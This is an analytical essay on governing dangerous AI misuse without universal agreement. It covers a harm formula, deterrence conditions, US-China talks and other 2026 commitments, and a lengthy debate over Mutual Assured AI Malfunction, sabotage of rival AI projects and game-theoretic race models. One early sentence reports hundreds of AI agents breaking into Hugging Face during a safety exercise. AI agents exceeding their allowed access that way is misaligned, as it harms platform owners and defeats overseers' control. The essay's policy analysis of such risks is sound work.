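# Whether deterrence and layered defences can substitute for universal agreement in governing dangerous AI misuse

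## The problem, the ways to reduce harm, and what states have agreed so far

Dangerous misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by attacking a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Governments can try to limit it with rules on who may build and run the most capable systems, and they can prepare for the attacks that those rules fail to prevent. Both tasks are harder because models, chips and skilled people cross borders easily, while a government's legal authority mostly ends at its own borders.

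The most complete answer would be a universal agreement, meaning binding rules accepted by every state able to develop or host dangerous AI. No such agreement exists. Some states may refuse to join one (holdouts), and others may sign and then secretly break the rules. Either situation is called partial compliance. The dispute is over what can substitute for universal agreement: threats of punishment, layered safeguards, the capacity to recover, or smaller groups of states that go ahead without the rest.

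### Who might misuse AI, and what misuse is not

Possible attackers differ in what they want and what they have to lose. Hostile states have the most money and skill, but also territory, trade and leaders that another state can threaten. State-backed groups, such as hacking teams that a government funds or tolerates, draw on some of that skill and let their sponsor deny involvement. Criminals mostly want money, and some work from countries that will not extradite them. Terrorists may want the harm itself, and some are willing to die for it, so a threat of trade sanctions that might deter a government has little effect on them.

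A separate danger is a state's bid for dominance, in which it tries to use AI to gain a decisive lead over its rivals. This is the danger that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects) is meant to contain. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. According to VOA, for instance, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026.

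Officials often treat these dangers as one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, has said that the talks could cover both uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November he offered American dominance as an answer to misuse, calling the US lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguished the dangers more clearly when she spoke to VOA, putting accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research in one category and deliberate attacks with AI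 in another.

These dangers need different remedies. Punishment cannot discourage a runaway agent, though it may make the company that runs the agent more careful. A bid for dominance comes from a known government and probably needs large data centres that take a long time to build, whereas almost anyone can carry out a criminal attack, and it can take only a few hours. The victim of an intrusion may not know at first which danger it faces. Attribution, which means identifying an attacker with enough confidence to act, therefore has to establish intent as well as identity.

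### Four places to reduce harm

A short formula shows where each kind of policy does its work:

expected harm per year = N × a × s × H

| Factor | Meaning | Policy that acts on it most directly | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of actors with the capability | Agreement and nonproliferation | 1,000 |
| a | Attempts per actor per year | Deterrence | 0.01 |
| s | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Layered defences | 0.1 |
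| H | Harm per successful attack | Resilience | Left open |

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability, or what is needed to build it, from spreading to more actors. Layered defences, also called defence in depth, are several safeguards in series, so that an attack must get through all of them. For example, a model might refuse the request, a company might watch for suspicious accounts, a supplier might screen orders for dangerous materials, and a target might keep its software well patched. Resilience is the capacity to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover from it.

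The values in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. If a thousand actors each try once a century, they make ten attempts a year, and if one attempt in ten works, one attack a year succeeds. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold cut in any one of the first three, or split among them, reduces that to one success a decade. Halving each of N, a and s reduces it to one success every eight years.

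The hope that other measures can substitute for universal agreement rests on this arithmetic. A government that cannot reduce N, because a holdout keeps supplying the capability, can in principle get the same reduction in harm by lowering a, s or H. But the changes required may be large. If someone published a dangerous model for anyone to copy and N rose from 1,000 to 100,000, with nothing else changed, s would have to fall from one in ten to one in a thousand to hold the number of successes steady.

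An average is also a poor guide when a single success would be catastrophic. If there are ten independent attempts in a year, each with a one in ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If better defences cut s to one in a hundred, that probability falls to about 10% a year, but it is still about 63% over ten years. That risk may be acceptable for an attack that a society could absorb, such as the theft of money, but it is plainly unacceptable for an engineered pandemic, where protection must come from reducing H or keeping N very small.

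The formula wrongly treats all actors as alike. Suppose that 990 of the thousand are amateurs who each try once a century with a one in twenty chance of success, while ten are professional teams who each try once a year with a one in two chance. The amateurs then produce about half a success a year and the professionals five. Multiplying the averages for the whole group gives only about one, because it leaves out that the most active attackers are also the most skilled. A policy that disarmed half of the amateurs would cut the number of successes by less than 5%. To guide a choice between policies, expected successes have to be calculated separately for each actor, or at least for each group, and then added.

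The factors also affect one another. Lowering s can lower a, since an attacker who expects to fail may not try. Resilience can have a similar effect, because an attacker gains less when the target can withstand the attack or recover quickly. A smaller N leaves investigators with fewer suspects, which makes attribution easier and so strengthens threats of punishment. Other links increase the risk. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so a high a can raise s over time, and defending one target well may only lead them to attack a weaker one. A single AI model can raise several factors at once, since it may give more people the capability, make each attempt cheaper and increase its chance of success.

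### When an attack pays

Deterrence works on a through the attacker's own calculation. In the simplest version, an attack pays only if

s·G > q·P + K

where s is again the chance of success, G is what the attacker gains from success, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, P is the penalty, and K is the cost of mounting the attack. The left side is the expected gain and the right side the expected cost. Put G at 100, s at 0.1, q at 0.05, P at 100 and K at 2. The attacker expects to gain 10 and to lose 7, and goes ahead.

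A defender can reverse that result by raising the attacker's expected cost or lowering the expected gain. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards. If better investigation doubles q to 0.1, the expected cost rises to 12, which exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. If better safeguards cut s to 0.06, the expected gain falls to 6, which is less than the expected cost of 7. Unlike punishment, denial still stops some attacks when it fails to discourage the attacker, because s is lower.

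The condition assumes that the attacker risks punishment whether or not the attack works. If victims pursue only successful attacks, as they often do, the expected penalty shrinks to s·q·P and the condition becomes s·(G − q·P) > K. When K is close to zero, as it may be for an attack that software runs automatically and repeats at will, the attacker goes ahead whenever G exceeds q·P, almost regardless of s. Safeguards then still block attempts but no longer discourage them. For denial to deter, a failed attempt has to harm the attacker, for example through a blocked account, an exposed tool or a criminal charge.

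A threat of punishment must also be credible. The factor q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, multiplied by the chance that the victim then acts. If these chances are 50% and 10%, q is 0.05, as in the example. Better forensic work alone can at most double q, to 0.1. Raising it further depends on the victim's willingness to act, and a victim may hesitate to punish a nuclear-armed state or a trading partner, however good the evidence.

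The attacker must also know about the threat, including which acts would trigger it, and must believe that holding back will avoid the penalty. The quantities in the condition are all the attacker's estimates, so a person who overrates s or underrates q may attack even when the true values make it a bad choice. For someone who expects to die in the attack, P is close to zero unless the threat extends to something else they value. When P is near zero, a defender can change only K and the left side of the inequality.

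### What states had agreed by December 2026

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

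The talks cover misuse, at least on paper. The Chinese account of the summit, quoted in a War on the Rocks analysis (2026), included a commitment to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". But neither the dialogue nor the channel has technical or institutional checks to verify that parties keep to the rules, or any means of enforcement. The analysis therefore classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and not as arms control.

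The second round of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had already held a first exchange within their trade talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Before travelling to Shenzhen for the November summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, Bessent said that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. UDN, a Taiwanese newspaper, then gave 27 November as the confirmed date in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

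In December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* in The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. They could still have met on the 27th, a week after the Shenzhen summit, but this is little evidence of a working institution.

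Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers how the two countries' armed forces use AI and does not address misuse by criminals, terrorists or hackers.

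Of the four factors, a channel between Washington and Beijing can help with deterrence, though it removes no one's capability and blocks no attack. A government that can ask a rival about an intrusion and share evidence may find it easier to tell an accident from an attack, and it can state a threat privately and clearly. In October 2016, according to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used the hotline with Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the American election. According to the same analysis, confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression by themselves, though a breach of shared expectations may give early warning.

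Even this modest function needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in The Tribune, argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, made much the same point at a Hong Kong forum and urged the two sides to align their definitions, The Free Press Journal reported. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close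 to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA.

A wider group of states has asked for more, but without making binding commitments. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief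 Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The Call is a political statement. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no testing, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The Tribune reported that India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either. The signatories did not explicitly ask for AI development to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, so their request was not extreme. If governments turned the Call into law, testing before release could lower s by catching models that help attackers too readily, and rules on who may obtain such models could lower N. Both effects would depend heavily on two non-signatories, the United States and China, which lead in AI.

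The United States and China seem to have different reasons for staying out. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Beijing says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak, so its absence from a statement that proposes a UN institution is harder to explain. China may prefer a process it can shape from the start. The Tribune's harsher explanation is that Beijing is happy to sound principled while conceding nothing on capability.

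Britain has since proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it plans to seek in 2027 through its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Announcing the plan on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For now it is a proposal and binds no one. The G20 is a sensible forum in one respect, since it includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, which are all missing from the Call. It does not include North Korea or Iran.

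Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The accord may improve safeguards at some of the companies whose models matter most, which would lower s for attackers who rely on those models. It places no duty on states or on developers that did not sign, and attackers can look for models elsewhere.

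The measures that do have legal force are national, and governments impose them on each other without agreement. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it added rules against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies renting high-end chips remotely in third countries, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). These nonproliferation controls mainly target China's national capacity, so they bear more on the contest for dominance than on misuse by small groups. Beijing's proposal to control exports of Chinese AI tools capable of hacking is more relevant to misuse.

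The evidence that the chip controls work is mixed. A News noted that the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but that Alibaba was already training its next flagship model on chips of its own design. Trump himself conceded of China, in remarks carried by KJZZ, that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Some chips also get around the controls. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of the controls, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside.

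## The case for deterrence between rival states

Export controls slow a rival's AI programme by denying it chips. A more drastic policy is to threaten to disable the programme if it comes close to giving its owner dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence based on that threat. They think the United States and China could restrain each other this way long before the two countries trust each other enough to sign a treaty.

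### How the standoff is supposed to work

The argument begins with the danger of falling far behind a rival in AI. Superintelligence, in this literature, means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that alone had it could design new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might defeat its rivals in every contest short of nuclear war. It might also learn to find their missile submarines or shoot down their missiles, and then even a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect them.

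A small lead could become a large one through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade of research in a year. A rival that started its own recursion six months late would, at the end of that year, be four and a half years behind at the old pace of progress.

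Such a project endangers everyone if its owner loses control of the AI, and puts rival states at the owner's mercy if it keeps control. A rival government therefore has a reason to stop the project without waiting to learn which will happen. The United States, for example, reasoned similarly in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

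Large AI projects are hard to protect. They need enormous data centres, and no one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that putting one underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff would remain a danger, and a rival could strike during construction.

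A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have a ladder of options:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres or their power plants
5. broader hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI

The lower rungs give the other side a chance to back down, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

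If both governments expect a bid for dominance to end in sabotage, neither has much reason to make one. Each holds back mainly because its project would probably fail, which is deterrence by denial, though the highest level of escalation adds punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, because the two sides only have to recognise the position they are already in. They therefore call MAIM the default, and they expect it to postpone superintelligence, though not for decades.

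To maintain the standoff, they want each government to tell its rival which projects it would regard as threatening, place data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for the rival to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They also favour formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The scheme therefore involves some negotiation early on, even though it can start without any.

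### Moratoriums and terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium under which the major powers would stop work once tests showed that a model had hazardous abilities such as hacking. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, so few would give them up. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. They say a treaty that could not be verified would be "toothless", and that states would break it unless it was backed by a threat of force.

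This objection is strong against a promise that nobody can check or enforce, but some moratorium proposals include both checks and force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting frontier development, wrote in 2023 that signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such proposals differ from MAIM on what governments should forbid and whether they should agree on it first.

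MAIM is meant to deter states. It assumes an opponent with a large, visible AI project to lose and leaders who weigh consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues regard "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) as less predictable, so the second part of their strategy, nonproliferation, would deny these actors the capability. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect the weights of powerful models (the trained parameters, which let a thief run a copy), and press companies to detect and block malicious use. Deterrence between states also depends on some of this work, because an agreed escalation ladder is of little use if an extremist group acquires a large stock of chips.

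MAIM is therefore at best an indirect remedy for misuse. It might give defenders time by delaying the most dangerous future systems, but it does not stop a criminal from using a model that already exists.

### Red lines and what rivals can see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the scheme against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Its capability and its will to act must both be credible. The threatened loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

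Abecassis thinks MAIM's greatest weakness is its red lines. Automated AI research grows out of ordinary programming tools in small steps, none of which looks like a provocation. By the time AI is fully automating its own improvement, there may be little time left to react. MAIM is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

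In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion is a usable red line, since most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence. If that proves too late, they say, better transparency would let governments draw an earlier one. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

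The grid example supports the case for deterrence less than its proponents suggest. Rivals may have left the grid alone for reasons other than deterrence. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion would be harder to notice because it would take place inside a company's computers. The proponents' stronger point is that governments could clarify vague lines through continuing talks, possibly in the new US-China dialogue.

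Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states may struggle to detect a rival's progress in AI. Counting chips and data centres may miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials with what the Chinese company had achieved at low cost. Progress may also come in jumps too quick for spies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Espionage can also cause a crisis, because a government that discovers foreign spies in an AI company cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or to steal its secrets.

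Arnold fears both missing a real bid for dominance and attacking a harmless project. The second error could be common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is attempting a recursion, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and of a false one 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two in three alarms would be false, even though the agencies are right nine times out of ten. A government could wait for confirmation, but in a fast recursion it might then be too late to act.

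Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that without a MAIM arrangement, rivals would still spy on each other and panic, and would have fewer ways to calm down. This is a fair point, but a declared readiness to sabotage also gives rivals a new reason to hide their most important work, and Arnold expects them to respond with secrecy and disinformation. Whether MAIM improves visibility overall depends on whether inspections begin before rivals hide that work.

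### What a determined racer has to lose

Even a clear and credible threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the think tank RAND, point out that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or suffers sabotage. The threat therefore gives it little extra reason to stop. Abecassis also finds the threat weak, because sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, and the risk of delay is a small deterrent when the prize is world dominance.

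Sabotage can deter a racing state at a much lower probability if it also carries a penalty. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, continuing costs 5 more than stopping, and d is the chance that sabotage destroys the project. Racing is worthwhile as long as (1 − d) × 100 is greater than 5, so the chance of sabotage has to exceed 95% before the state gives up. If the saboteur also imposes a penalty of 100 when it destroys the project, racing is worthwhile only while (1 − d) × 100 is greater than 5 + 100d, and a 48% chance of sabotage is enough to deter.

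Imposing a penalty that large means attacking targets other than the AI project, which is the highest step on the escalation ladder. Abecassis warns that this would turn MAIM from a fairly stable form of deterrence into a much more dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions and could justify sterner measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a government expecting such a response would race at all costs.

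The first part of this answer changes the claim from preventing superintelligence to slowing it. A delay could still be valuable, especially if defenders used the time well. The last part relies on the prospect of harsher measures, so Abecassis's warning about escalation still applies.

The RAND commentary also calls threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive" and warns that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics mistake self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They answer the warning about bad intelligence the same way they answer Arnold.

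Each state is likely to see its own lead as defensive and its rival's as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that most frontier AI companies plan to automate AI research. If the red line is recursion, in which AI carries out AI research, American companies would cross it by following their ordinary business plans, and the US government would have to restrain its own industry to avoid giving China a reason to strike. That is a large political demand for a scheme meant to work without an agreement.

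### The nuclear comparison

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate with devastating force. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists seven features that made the nuclear version work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The means of retaliation survive a first strike and will almost certainly hit their targets. Nuclear weapons do not easily slip out of their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI development lacks some of these features and that the rest are in doubt.

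Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on sabotage rather than retaliation. A state would sabotage a threatening project before it was finished, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it would not need to be able to strike back after an attack. They also argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

This answers the comparison with nuclear retaliation, but the saboteur could still face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering disabling an American data centre would have to take that seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of ambiguous American threat as proof that deterrence works, but here it would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Iran had no nuclear weapons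 with which to answer an attack on its programme, but the United States and China both have them.

The claim about attribution also raises a problem. Anonymous sabotage may slow a project, but the victim cannot tell from the attacks which line it crossed or what would make them stop. Hendrycks and Khoja want early escalation to serve as a warning when other communication has failed, which works only if the victim knows who sent it.

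### From threats to verification

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply for the wider dispute is that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They argue that wary governments will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and will not build an inspection system without a pressing reason. They think mutual vulnerability provides that reason, and that inspections could eventually replace espionage and sabotage.

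On this account, deterrence replaces an agreement only for a time. Unlike those who want a treaty now, its supporters expect threats to bring governments to negotiate, while critics fear that the threats will start a war first. Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which rivals can see more easily. This would delay many of AI's benefits. Others at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry better able to withstand an attack.

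### One estimate of whether it would happen

Oscar Delaney has also tried to put a number on MAIM as a prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. The argument then needs three premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (70%).
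- China acts to prevent this, and its attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the chance that the resulting standoff would last or that it would be good for the world. The same three figures also give the probabilities of the other outcomes:

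| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The second premise already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is the sum of the last two rows, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then shows restraint. The row above it is the most worrying, because China's sabotage is effective but the United States presses on. On these figures, that happens in two of every five cases of effective sabotage.

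The inputs are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. The definition may also leave out the most successful deterrence. If Washington expected sabotage and never began to race, there would be no attacks or delay to count under the second premise, although Delaney mentions that possibility.

Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them without missiles. That would conflict with the nonproliferation half of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for strong protection of model weights. A company could perhaps keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to the best state hackers, but the margin is narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues even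 list the theft of weights among the covert measures on their escalation ladder, and each stolen copy could reach someone willing to misuse it.

### When the fear of disaster does not slow a race

MAIM relies on the fear of sabotage. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, argues that the fear of catastrophe alone would not deter rival states, though many people hope it would, as it is often said to have deterred nuclear powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, and compares the race with a nuclear standoff.

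In the nuclear case, a state that does not strike keeps the status quo, which the model values at zero. If it strikes first, it gains a prize worth V with probability π, the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal. Otherwise it suffers retaliation, at a cost of D. The attack itself costs I. A first strike therefore pays only if V exceeds the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D = 100 and I = 1, the threshold is (1 + 50) / 0.5 = 102 when π is 0.5, and (1 + 90) / 0.1 = 910 when π is 0.1. A worse war or a lower chance of success makes attacking less attractive.

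In the AI race, V is the value of an AGI that does what its owner wants, π is the chance that it turns out that way, and D is the cost of a catastrophe that harms both states equally if it does not. I is the cost of deployment. The state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that waits can expect −(1 − π)D, because the winner takes the whole prize but a failure hurts everyone. The term for disaster is the same in both, so it drops out when a state compares them, and the threshold for deploying is

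V* = I / π

With the same numbers this gives 2 when π is 0.5 and 10 when π is 0.1, however large D becomes.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. For π = 0.5, it runs from 2 to 102. If V is 50, for instance, a state expects to lose 26 by deploying and 50 by waiting, so it deploys. A larger D widens the region because it raises the V at which deployment is worthwhile but not the V at which states race.

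The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that a state that waits will see its rival deploy anyway. If both would wait, the payoff from waiting is zero, the nuclear formula applies again, and D restrains both sides. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, states choose before a race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a failure exceeds the advantage of being first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Deterrence therefore depends in large part on whether Washington and Beijing can each convince the other that they would wait.

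The exact cancellation also requires both states to be equally good at making AGI safe. Suppose one state estimates its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. Tan's formula for unequal safety then gives a threshold of (1 − 100 × 0.1) / 0.5 = −18, so the state would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. If it estimates the rival's chance at 0.6 instead, the threshold rises to 22. D strongly affects the threshold in both cases, and it leads a state that thinks itself more careful than its rival to deploy sooner.

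The winner-takes-all assumption can fail too. If the loser receives a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes I / ((1 − 2S)π). When π is 0.5, increasing the loser's share from zero to 40% raises the threshold from 2 to 10, and an equal split removes any reason to be first. A laggard that could quickly copy or steal the leader's model, as Wildeford and Delaney think China might, would be somewhat like a loser who shares the prize.

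Tan's model does not include sabotage, but adding it shows what MAIM could contribute. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys does not cancel out. If Q is the expected penalty, the threshold becomes (I + Q) / π. With π at 0.5, a penalty of 50 raises the threshold from 2 to 102, the top of the original suicide region, so a state would no longer deploy at any value in that region. Tan's stricter test, under which the deploying state must also take account of the harm to its rival, requires an expected penalty of 100 and a threshold of 202. Tan makes the same algebraic point about financial collateral that a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. In this setting, a targeted threat can deter a racer that fear of shared disaster cannot, provided that the racer believes the threat and cannot escape it.

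Tan argues that reliable information from monitoring would calm both sides while AGI was distant, but warns that near the end it could push the side that was behind to deploy an unsafe system, because that side could see it was about to lose. MAIM's supporters expect sabotage at about the same time, so this would be the most dangerous phase under either theory.

### Evidence from wargames

No two states have yet gone through such a standoff, so researchers have looked for evidence in simulation games. In *Intelligence Rising*, which academics have run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. Governments that fell behind sometimes turned to military action, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other. The sabotage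 slowed both programmes, but Abecassis had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt AI development, and calls the sample limited.

Of the several games RAND has built, Breakwater tests MAIM's central question most directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game, which examines when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they accept, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

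In an earlier RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. A separate RAND study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, likewise concluded that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. MAIM needs governments to hold these beliefs strongly enough to make the threat of sabotage credible, but governments that hold them strongly may attack before a rival crosses a red line.

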